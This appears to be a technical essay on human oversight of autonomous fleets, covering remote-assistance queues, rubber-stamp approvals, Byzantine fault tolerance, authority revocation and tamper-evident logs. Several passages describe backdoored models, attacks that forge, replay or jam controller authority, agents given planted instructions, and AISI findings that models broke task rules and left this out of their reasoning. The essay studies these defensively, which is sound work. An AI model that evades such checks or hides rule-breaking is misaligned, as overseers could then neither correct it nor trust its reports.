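Since 1 July 2026, California's AB 1777 has required operators to staff a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. This deals with the 53-minute call, but the person who answers still needs a way to move the car. In March, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found no federal standards for remote assistance. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, the number an outsider would most need to estimate the effect of a surge.

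Three days after the hotline rule took effect, about a dozen Waymos got stuck in San Francisco's Fourth of July traffic. Some ran out of battery, and roadside crews and tow trucks had to clear them, according to Clark (2026), *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. This incident was much smaller, but one event again disabled several cars at once.

In November, California banned Waymo from its freeways for the opposite fault, after its cars drove into active construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). A company that makes its cars more decisive in response to a blackout has to avoid causing more of these errors.

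### The queue in the repair fleet

Suppose the repair fleet's 600 machines share 15 supervisors, each of whom takes one minute to answer a request. Each machine works for an hour, sends a request, and stops working until it gets an answer.

Little's law gives the number of supervisors this keeps busy. In any system that is in a steady state, the average number of things inside equals the average rate at which they arrive, multiplied by the average time each one stays:

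L = λ × W

If an average of two customers enter a shop every minute and each stays for ten minutes, the shop contains 20 customers on average. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds however irregular the arrivals are.

On a normal day, each machine works for 60 minutes and then spends one minute with a supervisor. The fleet therefore sends 600 ÷ 61 = 9.8 requests a minute, which keeps about 10 of the 15 supervisors busy. If the requests are independent, a standard queueing formula gives roughly a one in ten chance that a machine has to wait, and an average wait of about 12 seconds if it does.

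Now suppose that a storm makes the site unfamiliar, and each machine needs help after only 10 minutes of work. If supervisors were always free, the cycle would be 11 minutes and the fleet would send about 55 requests a minute. But 15 supervisors can answer only 15. Little's law also applies to the whole fleet, with 600 machines in the cycle and 15 completing it each minute:

600 = 15 × W, so W = 40 minutes

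Each machine spends 10 of those 40 minutes working, 1 with a supervisor and 29 waiting. At any moment, 15 × 10 = 150 machines are working and 450 are idle.

| Work between requests | Supervisors busy | Machines working | Machines standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10 | 590 | 10 |
| 39 minutes | 15 | 585 | 15 |
| 20 minutes | 15 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 minutes | 15 | 150 | 450 |
| 5 minutes | 15 | 75 | 525 |

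The table ignores random variation, which would cause some waiting even at 39 minutes. It shows why a centre can look well staffed until shortly before it fails. More frequent requests barely reduce the work done until all 15 supervisors are busy. After that, halving the time between requests halves the work done.

A sudden event is harder still. If all 600 machines send a request at the same moment, the last one waits about 40 minutes, even though the centre had five supervisors to spare a minute earlier. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study how to staff a remote support centre when requests arrive in large batches. They show that such a queue behaves like a reservoir that fills suddenly and then drains. If batches double in size, a centre needs about twice as many people to keep waits the same, even if its average workload has not changed. They also find that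 remote centres need substantially fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car, so a company has good reason to use one despite this weakness.

The queue also remains after the storm ends. If 435 machines are still waiting then, the supervisors need at least another 29 minutes to answer them.

### Ways to shorten the queue

The fleet's owners could respond in several ways, and most of them give up some oversight.

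| Remedy | Effect when machines need help every 10 minutes | Oversight given up |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | 55 supervisors can keep up | None, if the extra staff are as good |
| Ranking requests | Urgent requests go first, but about 450 machines still stand still | Prompt answers for everyone else |
| One answer for a whole area | The load can return to about 10 busy supervisors | A look at each individual site |
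| Wider local authority | If machines settle three in four questions alone, 15 supervisors can just keep up | The chance to refuse those actions beforehand |
| Fewer active machines | 15 supervisors can serve 165 machines without a queue | None |

Hiring 40 more supervisors would let a human decide every request, but on a normal day 45 of the 55 would have nothing to do. The owners could share reserve supervisors with other fleets if the same storm would not hit them all. Reserve supervisors would get less practice than the regular team, however, and would start work on the team's worst day.

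Ranking matters most when a few requests are far more urgent than the rest, such as one from a machine blocking an ambulance. The machine may not detect that it is blocking the ambulance, so people on the street need a way to raise its priority. Smith points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so the best order may depend on which car has to move first. A system that ranks each car separately can't account for this. Low-ranked machines may wait for hours if urgent requests keep arriving, so their waits need a time limit too.

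When requests have the same answer, the most efficient remedy is to answer once for the whole area, roughly as Waymo's blackout marking does. In the repair fleet, a supervisor could confirm once that a power cut has turned off the warning lights on every pump, and the machines would then send only their usual hourly requests. However, a supervisor's mistake would affect every site at once. Even a sound general answer will have exceptions. During the San Francisco blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where treating the signal as a four-way stop would be a mistake. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 partly because of problems with manually controlled intersections. Like a mandate, an answer for an area therefore needs a time limit and stopping conditions, such as a person giving hand signals.

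Machines send fewer requests if a mandate gives them wider local authority beforehand. If they may settle three of every four questions alone, each sends a request every 40 minutes instead of every 10, and together they keep about 14.6 supervisors busy. As in an outage, wider authority suits repairs that people can undo. Widening it during a surge merely because the queue is long would be unwise, since the event that caused the surge has also made the machines' situation less familiar.

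In a severe surge, an operator can park most of its machines without reducing the amount of work the fleet does. A jammed fleet of 600 has 150 machines at work. If 435 of the 600 park somewhere safe, the other 165 get answers without a queue, so 150 are still at work at any moment and none is stuck halfway through a job. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available cars if necessary. The arithmetic supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended service earlier. Suspending early matters because a car already waiting in an intersection cannot easily park.

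### Approvals too fast to be a review

The queue would also disappear if the supervisors answered faster. If each machine sends a request after every 10 minutes of work, 15 supervisors could keep up by spending about 15 seconds on each request instead of a minute. The machines would be moving again, and the records would show a human approval for every action. But if a proper check takes a minute, most of these approvals would be nominal, because the supervisors would have approved the requests without enough time to tell whether they should refuse them.

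A supervisor's answer can be both short and careful. Waymo's assistants normally respond within seconds, and some of their tasks are as simple as checking whether a car is clean. The company measures their performance by both correctness and handling time. These goals conflict when a queue builds up, and handling time is easier to measure immediately.

Companies also argue that their cars would reject bad advice, but that protection has failed at least once. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Nothing published about the case shows that the assistant was rushed.

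Review can weaken even without a surge. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on existing research and 14 expert interviews to study how people might detect AI systems operating outside human control. They conclude that as agents prove useful, operators examine their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. This is expert judgement, not measurement, but the same could plausibly happen to the repair fleet's supervisors. After a thousand sound requests, a supervisor has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, and a surge gives them another reason not to check it.

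An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage. People still validate the targets, but the article questions whether exhausted analysts can meaningfully re-evaluate so many. That depends on how many analysts share the work. At 12,000 targets a week, one analyst on duty at all times would have about 50 seconds for each, while 20 on duty would have almost 17 minutes.

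The article recommends deciding openly which decisions people will make, and requiring individual approval only for those that are slow and high-stakes. Ukraine's Octopus drones, for example, intercept incoming Russian drones without separate approval, because waiting for it during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. An approval that supervisors have no time to give properly is worse than an openly delegated decision, because it makes a supervisor answerable for what the machine in effect decided.

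The owners can test whether supervisors are still reviewing requests carefully. They could occasionally insert a simulated request that a careful supervisor would refuse, such as one to cut a cable that feeds the hospital, and compare how many are approved on quiet days and during surges. They could also set a minimum review time for irreversible repairs and let the queue grow when there are too many. The machines would do less work during a storm, but supervisors would still have time to review these repairs and refuse harmful ones.

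## Security and evidence when regions act alone

Most of the failures described so far were accidents, but an attacker can also take over a controller. An outage makes this worse because supervisors can neither watch an isolated region nor revoke its keys. When the link returns, they have to work out what happened from records that the attacker may have written.

### One central target or several regional ones

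An attacker who takes over a regional controller commands 200 repair machines, rather than the 600 they would command through a single central controller. However, regional controllers are usually easier to attack. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) contrasts guarded data centres with equipment in factories, public spaces and remote sites, where someone can open a device, extract its keys or install altered firmware (the software built into the hardware). Such devices are also harder to patch because they vary in type, and fewer of their records reach the centre because their links are unreliable.

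Suppose that, in a given year, an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over a central controller and a 5% chance of taking over each regional one, and that these events are independent.

| | One central controller | Three regional controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one takeover | 1% | 14% |
| Machines taken over per year, on average | 6 | 30 |
| Chance of losing all 600 machines | 1% | About 0.01% |

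With these hypothetical numbers, regional control makes a takeover more likely but a total loss much rarer. That benefit disappears if the regions share a weakness. If one software flaw lets an attacker take over all three controllers, the chance of losing the whole fleet is about 5%, which is higher than with a central controller. To avoid shared weaknesses, Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, recommend that each computer in a group run different software and have a different password and administrator. For three repair regions, this would mean paying for much of the software three times.

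A fleet with regional controllers still has a centre, and an attacker there could sign new mandates for every region. The owners can reduce this risk by requiring signatures from two offices to widen a mandate but from only one to narrow it. An attacker who controls one office could then stop the fleet's work but not give the machines new powers.

### Attacks on an isolated region

An attacker who copies the far controller's signing key can send that controller's machines orders that look genuine, and the centre cannot cancel the key during an outage. The damage is smaller if the key works only for that region, expires soon, and cannot override the limits that each machine enforces for itself. Secure hardware can prevent the key from being copied, but an attacker who controls the computer may still be able to make the hardware sign orders until they lose access to the computer.

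Attackers can also mislead a region without forging anything, by replaying the centre's old permission to work on the mislabelled valves and blocking the later ban. The old permission passes every signature check because the centre signed it. Version numbers protect a machine that has already received the ban, but not one that has received only the old rules. Each set of rules therefore needs an expiry time, or machines should accept it only with a recent heartbeat that identifies the version in force.

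Tampering with a local AI model can be hard to notice. Sen and Dasgupta describe poisoned models that work normally until a particular input triggers a wrong answer, so ordinary tests may never reveal the fault. If the regions train a shared model together, a compromised region can send false updates that damage every region's copy. A controller can check the developer's signature on a model each time it starts, which detects a substituted file but not a model poisoned before the developer signed it. Attackers can also give false sensor readings to an intact model. Limits that a separate program enforces matter more in these cases because they still apply when the model is wrong.

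An attacker can jam a link without any access to the controller. Castro and Liskov note that delaying a computer's messages is generally easier than taking control of it. If a region normally needs approval to cut a cable but may cut without approval when the link fails, a jammer can remove the approval step. Losing contact should therefore never give a region new permissions. A jammer could then still stop work that needs the centre and keep a stolen key usable until it expires, but could not expand what the machines are allowed to do.

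A group of controllers that removes silent members has a related weakness. Suppose one of four controllers is compromised and the attacker delays messages from two honest ones. If the others treat the two as failed and remove them, the compromised controller has one of the two remaining votes. The number of votes needed for a decision should therefore not fall just because some controllers are silent.

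### Controllers that send conflicting messages

Ordinary quorums tolerate controllers that crash or lose contact, but only if the rest are honest. A controller with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different messages to different places. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which describes generals around a besieged city trying to agree on a plan while some of them are traitors.

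Suppose the near controller is the leader and orders the middle and far controllers to either open or close their ends of a shared pipe. Honest controllers must all do the same thing, and if the leader is honest, they must do what it ordered. The middle and far controllers can report to each other which order they received, but the messages are unsigned.

1. The near controller is honest and orders both to open. The far controller is compromised and tells the middle one that its order was to close. The middle controller must open, because its leader is honest.
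2. Now the near controller is compromised instead. It orders the middle controller to open and the far one to close, and the far controller reports its order truthfully. The middle controller has received the same messages as before, so it opens again.
3. With the roles reversed, the same argument requires the far controller to obey the order it received and close.
4. Two honest controllers have now done opposite things.

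Lamport and colleagues proved that, without signatures, participants can reach agreement only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal, no matter how many rounds of messages they exchange. Tolerating f compromised controllers therefore takes at least 3f + 1 controllers in total, so tolerating one takes four. Before Pease, Shostak and Lamport published *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, engineers generally assumed that three computers could tolerate one fault.

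With digital signatures, the far controller can no longer invent an order from the near one. If the near controller signs two conflicting orders, the others can compare them and see that their leader is compromised. According to Pease and colleagues, 2f + 1 computers are then enough, so three could tolerate one compromised computer. But a controller must know when it has seen every order that the others have seen, so messages must arrive within a known time, which can't be guaranteed during a partition.

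Castro and Liskov explain why 3f + 1 is again the minimum when messages may take arbitrarily long, even with signatures. With n controllers in total:

- Up to f controllers may never answer, so the system has to proceed after n − f answers.
- The silent controllers may be honest but slow, in which case f of the answers may come from compromised ones.
- That leaves n − 2f honest answers, which must outnumber the f false ones. So n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f.

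With four controllers, the system gets three answers, at least two of them honest, whereas with three controllers it would have to proceed after two answers, one of which might be false.

| Compromised controllers | Controllers needed | Votes needed for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |

The centre could serve as the fleet's fourth controller, but an outage counts toward the same fault limit as a compromised controller. If the far region is out of contact and the middle controller is compromised, only the near controller and the centre are left to vote honestly. The middle controller can't force through a false decision, but it can block every decision by refusing to vote.

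The count also assumes that controllers fail independently, and it guarantees only that they agree, not that their judgement is sound. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) proves that AI validators can all follow the voting protocol and still certify an invalid action because they all misjudge it. If every region runs the same poisoned model, extra votes add little protection.

AI agents may also be bad at reaching agreement by discussion. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested eight honest agents running Qwen3-14B, an open language model, with one to four saboteurs. The saboteurs rarely got the group to accept an invalid result, but they often prevented agreement. Groups without saboteurs also frequently failed to agree. It therefore seems better to have ordinary software count signed votes, and to vote only on facts that signatures can settle, such as whether a machine has a valid lease.

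### A runtime governed by votes

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes Enclawed, a system built this way that supervises AI agents running simulations on supercomputers. Metere works for the company that develops Enclawed and sells the security device it uses.

A group of coordinators votes on which programs may take irreversible actions. It works as follows:

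1. A security device on each machine holds a signing key and reports whether anyone has tampered with it. Each supervised program regularly sends the coordinators a heartbeat signed by the device. These heartbeats travel up to the coordinators, whereas the repair fleet's come down from the centre.
2. If the heartbeat is valid and reports no tampering, a coordinator proposes a short lease. The lease takes effect once a quorum has signed the numbered block of decisions that contains it. Each block includes a digital fingerprint of the one before.
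3. The program counts the lease from the moment it sent the heartbeat, using its own clock, and subtracts a safety margin. A slow link therefore shortens the usable lease, and the program always stops before the coordinators consider the lease expired.
4. A supervisor on the same machine checks the lease ten times a second. It pauses the program when the lease runs out, resumes it when a new one arrives, and kills it if the device reports tampering.

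Every change to the rules or the membership starts a new numbered period, called an epoch, and cancels all existing leases. A program that is out of contact does not receive notice of the new epoch, so it can continue under the old rules, but only until its lease expires. In the tests, leases lasted six or ten seconds.

A coordinator that crashes might lose its record of how it voted and sign something contradictory, so each coordinator records what it is about to sign. When the link returns after a partition, it requests the blocks it missed. On a restart, it also checks its stored blocks from the beginning, discards the first invalid block and everything after it, and gets the rest from the other coordinators. If it finds two valid but conflicting blocks with the same number, it halts and reports which coordinators signed both.

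With three coordinators, Enclawed requires all three signatures. Even two compromised coordinators cannot produce conflicting decisions, but the loss of any one stops the system. This is the same limit as before, in which three controllers can avoid contradicting each other but cannot also keep working when one fails. With four coordinators, three signatures are enough, so the system can continue after losing one.

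Metere ran 12 scenarios, 11 of them attacks, against a simulation with 16 supervised programs and four coordinators. All 12 ended as the design intended. These are the most relevant:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Shut down one coordinator | Work continued without a pause |
| Shut down two coordinators | All 16 programs paused after 3.2 seconds and resumed 1.3 seconds after the restart |
| Resend 623 recorded heartbeats | No lease was renewed |
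| Alter one coordinator's stored blocks | It discarded the altered part and recovered the original |
| One coordinator signs conflicting votes | The others expelled it and continued |
| Two coordinators sign conflicting final votes | The system expelled both and made no conflicting decisions |
| Two coordinators refuse to vote with the honest ones | Voting stopped and all programs paused |

In the last scenario, the system expelled nobody. Conflicting signatures prove misconduct, but a refusal to vote looks like a broken link, so people have to investigate.

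In other tests, 16 AI agents launched simulations, and some received planted instructions to start forbidden jobs. A separate program that checks each launch against fixed rules blocked all 24 forbidden launches and allowed all 108 permitted ones. The program does not check whether the agents' work is right, and in one complete run only five of the 16 agents reported a correct result.

All these tests ran on a single computer. Metere shut down coordinators but did not cut a real network between sites or test hostile message delays. The supervisor runs under the same user account as the program it supervises, so a program that takes over the account can stop the supervisor. Pausing is also much easier for a simulation than for a machine holding a pipe.

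By default, the coordinators expel a program that has gone about two lease lengths without a new lease, and an expelled identity can never rejoin. If the repair fleet's far region lost contact for 55 minutes while the other coordinators kept working, all 200 machines there would need new identities. The fleet would need a much longer limit or a way to readmit machines after a check.

### Testing with links cut on purpose

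Cutting a link during a test can reveal failures that don't appear when everything is connected. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied what happens when a message withdrawing an agent's authority gets most of the way to its destination. Eight gateways checked the agent's requests to use tools, and two receivers passed revocations to four gateways each.

The researchers cut only the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it appeared to the sender to have succeeded. Of 225 tool calls made afterwards, 112 went to the gateways behind the cut link, and all 112 took effect. With the link restored, no such calls took effect. The researchers repeated this 30 times on each of two separately built networks of 16 cloud computers and got the same result every time.

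Another test used an AI agent that chose its own next steps. When revocation worked, the gateways denied all 31 calls the agent made afterwards. With the link cut, 344 calls went through and made 145 changes to files and databases.

These tests show that a revocation can arrive without being enforced. The researchers also prove that no monitor can rule this out if its evidence ends at the receiver, because that evidence looks the same whether or not the gateways obey. Supervisors therefore need a confirmation from each gateway and separate evidence that no forbidden action took effect.

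The tests do not show how often this happens. The share of calls that got through, 49.8%, reflects how many the researchers had assigned to the gateways behind the cut. A successful test would also be limited, because it would cover only the gateways, calls and period that the testers chose, and not any gateway they forgot.

The repair fleet's centre and three regional controllers have six links between them. Each link can fail in either direction, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of working and broken channels. A simulation could try them all, but a failure can also begin at any point in any job and last for any length of time. Testers should therefore concentrate on cutting links when something is changing, such as just after the centre bans a repair, during a transfer of the crane, or just before a lease expires.

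Some tests should use the real equipment. When Metere switched from software keys to the actual security device, 12 more defects appeared. In one, a device's programs stayed on the list of members after the device was removed, because a removed device cannot sign a report of its own removal. Metere then added the rule that expels programs without a recent lease.

### What a region's records can prove

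After an outage, supervisors need to know what the region did. A chained log makes it hard to change old entries unnoticed. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short digital fingerprint, and each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

If somebody alters entry 41, h₄₁ changes, and so does every later fingerprint. Anyone with an authentic copy of a later fingerprint can detect the change. The region also signs its latest fingerprint, so nobody without its key can pass off a different log as the region's.

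A compromised region can still recalculate the whole chain and sign it again, so somebody else must have a copy of the fingerprint. Suppose the far region sends its latest fingerprint to the centre at 14:00, the link then fails, and an attacker takes over the controller at 14:20. By the time contact returns at 14:55, the attacker could have rewritten everything since 14:00 undetected, including 20 minutes of honest records, but nothing earlier. If each repair machine had stored the latest fingerprint once a minute, the attacker could rewrite only about the last minute of those honest records without contradicting the stored copies.

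Enclawed's log works similarly. The program that keeps it records each request before passing the request to the security device, and the device signs the log's latest fingerprint once a second. In the attack tests, the log held 13,420 records and 392 signatures, and all of them passed verification. However, an attacker who controls the computer might bypass the program and use the device directly.

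A chain of log entries cannot show that an entry was never written. If the far controller orders seven cable cuts but records only five, the five entries will still form a valid chain. Supervisors can find the other two cuts only from evidence outside that log.

| What a compromised region might do | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|
| Leave out a cable cut | The machine's own counter, or a cable that no longer carries current |
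| Delete the end of the log | A later fingerprint stored in another region |
| Show different logs to different people | A comparison of the signed fingerprints |
| Record false sensor readings | A sensor connected to another controller |

This evidence helps only if the attacker does not also control it. A machine's counter should therefore have its own key, which the regional controller cannot use.

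Hardware attestation gives the centre evidence of which software a machine has loaded. The centre sends a random number, as in the heartbeat checks, and a security chip on the machine signs it together with fingerprints of the firmware, controller program and AI model. The centre compares these fingerprints with those of the approved versions. Sen and Dasgupta point out that attestation needs careful key management, and that hardware varies too much for every device to support it easily.

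Even a valid attestation shows only which software a machine loaded, not what the software did or whether its sensors were accurate. An attacker could also run altered software during the outage and restore the approved version before the link returns. The chip can make this harder by counting restarts and including the count in its signed answer. An unexplained restart would give supervisors a reason to inspect the machine.

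Supervisors should not rely on an AI model's written reasoning as a record of what it did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening. In earlier AISI tests, described in Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five models broke the rules of a task at least once in 475 runs each. They often left this out of their written reasoning, and when the researchers asked, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. A written plan to break a rule is still worth investigating, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model followed the rules.

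### Proving that withdrawn authority can do nothing more

As the valve operation scheduled for 15:00 showed, an action can happen after the authority for it is withdrawn, so supervisors also need to know whether anything an agent started can still take effect. In their paper on revocation, Zhu and Wang propose a certificate for this. They use "quiescence" for the state in which withdrawn authority can no longer cause any new action.

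Their main example involves a remote worker. In the repair fleet, this could be a contractor whose queue holds the valve job from the water planner. When the supervisors shut the planner down at 14:00, its task system confirms the cancellation, its access token stops working, and its program exits. All three signs are accurate, but none concerns the contractor's queue, so the contractor's machine still opens the valve at 15:00. Cancelling all the contractor's work would again be too broad, because the contractor may also be working for the power planner.

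To issue a certificate, the system goes through five steps:

1. It permanently records the withdrawal, so nobody can grant new authority on the old basis. It also fixes a list of every service, queue and link that the old authority could have reached.
2. Each service that can carry out an action installs a "fence", a check that rejects any further action under the old authority.
3. Each service signs a report of the relevant work. It has to show that every job has ended, that it accepted the job before the fence was in place, or that the job now rests on different, valid authority.
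4. The system matches each message that one service sent with a record of what happened to it at the other end.
5. A separate program checks the reports and gives a verdict.

The fourth step is necessary because two services can both report honestly and still miss a job. One may report an empty queue just before a job arrives, while the other reports that it has nothing to send just before it sends that job.

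There are three possible verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and the old authority cannot cause new action in any listed place. "Not quiescent" means there is proof that something, such as a queued job, is still active. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, and there is no proof that anything is still active.

The "indeterminate" verdict matters most during an outage. If the far region cannot report, the verdict stays "indeterminate" however long the silence lasts. Zhu and Wang do not let a timeout, a majority vote or an agent's own statement that it has stopped change the verdict to "quiescent". Even if supervisors have good reason to think that the region's leases have expired, they should keep people away from the pipe until its report arrives, or send someone to close the valve by hand. If one service has proof of an active job, the verdict is "not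 quiescent" even while other services are silent, because the missing reports could not overturn that proof.

Zhu and Wang tested the design in 17 cases on a local system:

| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation confirmed, but nothing else done | 2 | The late action still took effect |
| Authority withdrawn, but no fence | 1 | Not quiescent: the late action still took effect |
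| Authority withdrawn and fence installed | 2 | Quiescent: the fence blocked the action |
| Restart, or a program with outdated information | 2 | Quiescent: the fence still worked |
| Work moved to different, valid authority | 1 | Quiescent: the work continued |
| Actions accepted before the fence | 1 | Quiescent, with a receipt for each action |
| A job still open, or a message in transit | 2 | Not quiescent |
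| A service that reveals too little, or a missing fence | 2 | Indeterminate |
| A repeated or conflicting request for a certificate | 1 | Exact repeat accepted, conflicting ones refused |
| Only part of the required authority | 1 | Refused |
| A report that mentions an unregistered message | 1 | Refused |
| An attempt to reopen a finished message | 1 | Refused |

All 17 outcomes matched what Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified. The first three rows show the tests mentioned earlier, in which only the service's own check, here called the fence, stopped an already scheduled action.

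The tests used no outside companies or real equipment, and the "actions" were harmless records on one system. They show that the program follows its rules in these cases, but not that a contractor's real queue would report everything. The broader safety claim comes from a mathematical proof, which applies only if its assumptions are true. The certificate does not cover any service missing from the list.

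Physical activity can also continue after a "quiescent" verdict. A valve that began to open before the fence was installed may still be opening, and work under other authority can continue. The certificate does not undo any damage.

For a compromised region, the proof's most important assumption is that the services installing fences and signing reports are trustworthy. An attacker who controls the far region's reporting program and its key could sign a false report and get a "quiescent" verdict while a job is still waiting. If supervisors suspect this, they should treat the region as indeterminate even if its report has a valid signature, and inspect its machines before anyone relies on the certificate.

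## Dividing decisions among central, regional and local controllers

The damage an isolated or compromised region can do depends on which decisions people let it make. They can assign each type of decision to the centre, a regional controller or the machine itself, and the best choice for one type may be the worst for another.

### The three arrangements compared

For the repair fleet, the pure versions of each arrangement would differ roughly as follows.

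| | One central controller | Three regional controllers | A controller in each machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network delay per decision | 20 to 600 ms | A few milliseconds | None |
| A region's link to the centre fails | 200 machines get no decisions | The region works under its last rules | Each machine works under its last rules |
| One controller fails | 600 machines affected | 200 machines affected | 1 machine affected |
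| Copies of the rules to keep in step | 1 | 3 | 600 |
| Logs an auditor has to combine | 1 | 3 | 600 |
| Main expense | Fast, reliable links | Three sites to run and protect | Computing power in every machine |

Sharma and Shah describe similar trade-offs in their proposal for an Agent Operating System. Their centralised profile keeps policy consistent and simplifies audits, but one failure or mistake affects everything, and the control service can become a bottleneck. They add that when this service is unreachable, the programs it governs must not treat its absence as permission to proceed.

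In Sharma and Shah's regional profile, each region enforces its own rules close to its users and data, using policy templates from the centre. Routine decisions therefore do not depend on a long-distance link, but news of a withdrawn permission can reach some regions late. Sharma and Shah propose that designers state how fresh each kind of information must be. News of a withdrawn permission may need to be much fresher than a report on how fast a service is running, and treating them alike would cause either needless waiting or decisions based on dangerously old information. They expect most organisations to end up with a hybrid. The paper is not backed by a large-scale test, so it is better evidence of what the trade-offs are than of how large they are.

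The average loss may be the same in all three columns, even though the row on controller failure seems to favour local control. Suppose every controller is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 6 of the 600 machines then lack a working controller under any of the three arrangements, but the arrangements differ in how the losses cluster. A single central controller leaves the whole fleet without decisions for about 88 hours a year. With three regional controllers, at least one region is down about 3% of the time, but all three are down together for only about half a minute a year. With 600 local controllers, a few machines are almost always out of action, but the whole fleet practically never stops.

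Adding one standby for the central controller would cut the fleet's downtime to about 53 minutes a year if the two controllers failed independently. The regional arrangement would need three standbys to reduce its average loss as much. As with takeovers, these gains shrink if the controllers share a weakness.

More controllers also cost more to run. *6G Resilience*, a white paper on future mobile networks (Alves, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025), points out that decentralisation makes a network more tolerant of faults but adds components that need power and maintenance. Checking permissions also takes time and computing power. Sharma and Shah suggest a fast path in which frequent, low-risk actions use a stored permission with an expiry time, while new or risky actions go through every check.

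### Centralised command, distributed control, decentralised execution

The US Air Force had to divide decisions between central and local controllers before anyone proposed doing so for AI agents. Traditionally, it used "centralized control, decentralized execution", in which one operations centre planned the air campaign and crews carried out the plan. Bursi, an Air Force major at the Naval War College, argues in *Centralized Command, Distributed Control, and Decentralized Execution* (2017) that this process depends on a constant flow of information, and that a region that lost contact with the operations centre would have to stop within 24 hours.

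Under the newer formula in the paper's title, a single commander still sets the aims and priorities, but regional commanders take over coordinating the aircraft in their own areas. Bursi rates contact between the commanders on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 and proposes three ways of planning.

| Planning cycle | When a region uses it | Who plans |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | The centre can follow the state of each region | Mostly the centre |
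| Distributed | Contact is at levels 2 to 5, with brief drops to 1 | The two share the work |
| Tasking by exception | Contact stays at level 1, for example for 24 hours | The region, from a plan prepared earlier |

In the distributed cycle, regions could take over slow work that needs little data, such as matching weapons to targets. The centre would keep work that needs a lot of data, such as analysing images. One advantage of tasking by exception, which dates from the Cold War, is that other regions already know roughly what an isolated region will do, so they can plan around it.

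Bursi considers the objection that dividing aircraft among regions leaves each region too weak to resist a massed attack. He mainly answers that decentralisation is unavoidable, but that does not make a weak region any stronger. He responds better to the objection that existing links are good enough, pointing out that an enemy will look for whatever weakness remains. The design is plausible, but Bursi demonstrates it only with an invented seven-day campaign, which does not show that it works.

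The formula suits the repair fleet better than the trigger does, because 200 machines that each take one step a second would take more than 17 million steps in 24 hours. A fleet of fast machines needs triggers measured in minutes.

### How the European power grid divides decisions by timescale

A power grid cannot wait for a central decision when a power station fails. Generation and consumption have to match at every moment, or the frequency of the alternating current drifts from its normal 50 hertz. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers of control that respond. Layers that act later generally cover a wider area. The row on protection draws on Alves and colleagues.

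| Time after the failure | Response | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Spinning generators give up stored energy, which slows the fall in frequency | Each generator |
| Milliseconds | Protective equipment isolates faults | Each substation or device |
| Seconds | Generators raise their output, which stops the fall (primary control) | Each generator |
| Tens of seconds to minutes | A controller restores 50 hertz and the planned cross-border flows (secondary control) | Each control area |
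| Minutes to hours | Markets and operators set new schedules | Whole areas and across borders |

Primary control needs no data link because every generator can measure the grid's frequency itself. A low frequency means the grid is short of power, so the generator raises its output in proportion. According to *Bio-inspired Microgrid Management based on Brain's Sensorimotor Gating* (2025), generators in small local grids can use the same method to share the load without fast communication.

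Secondary control covers a wider area. The grid companies of continental Europe set out its rules in their *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019), last amended in December 2025. Each area has a controller that recalculates the following error every one to five seconds:

error = (actual exports − planned exports) + K × (frequency − 50)

K is the extra power, in megawatts, that the area's generators and customers together provide for each hertz the frequency falls. In the policy's example, the whole grid provides 15,000 megawatts per hertz. Suppose an area that accounts for a tenth of this loses a 1,500-megawatt power station.

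1. The frequency settles 1,500 ÷ 15,000 = 0.1 hertz too low, at 49.9.
2. The area's own response supplies 150 megawatts, and the other 1,350 flow in from its neighbours.
3. The area's error is −1,350 + 1,500 × (−0.1) = −1,500, so its controller raises generation by 1,500 megawatts.
4. For the rest of the grid, the error is +1,350 + 13,500 × (−0.1) = 0, so secondary control there does nothing.

Each area can therefore work out from its own measurements whether the shortage is its own, without asking the others.

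Grid operators also plan for missing information. If the clocks that run on the grid's frequency drift too far, a central monitor sends out a slightly different frequency target for the next day, usually 49.99 or 50.01 hertz. An operator that does not receive the notice uses 50 hertz until it arrives, which is safe because the error is at most 0.01 hertz in all but exceptional cases. An area can also run its controller on frequency alone, or freeze the controller's output and let a person adjust it. A standby controller must be ready to take over, and a backup control room must be working within three hours.

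People at the top of the hierarchy step in only when the lower layers have not solved the problem. If the frequency stays more than 0.1 hertz off target for five minutes, one of two coordination centres phones the operators responsible. After ten minutes, it calls a conference to agree on joint measures.

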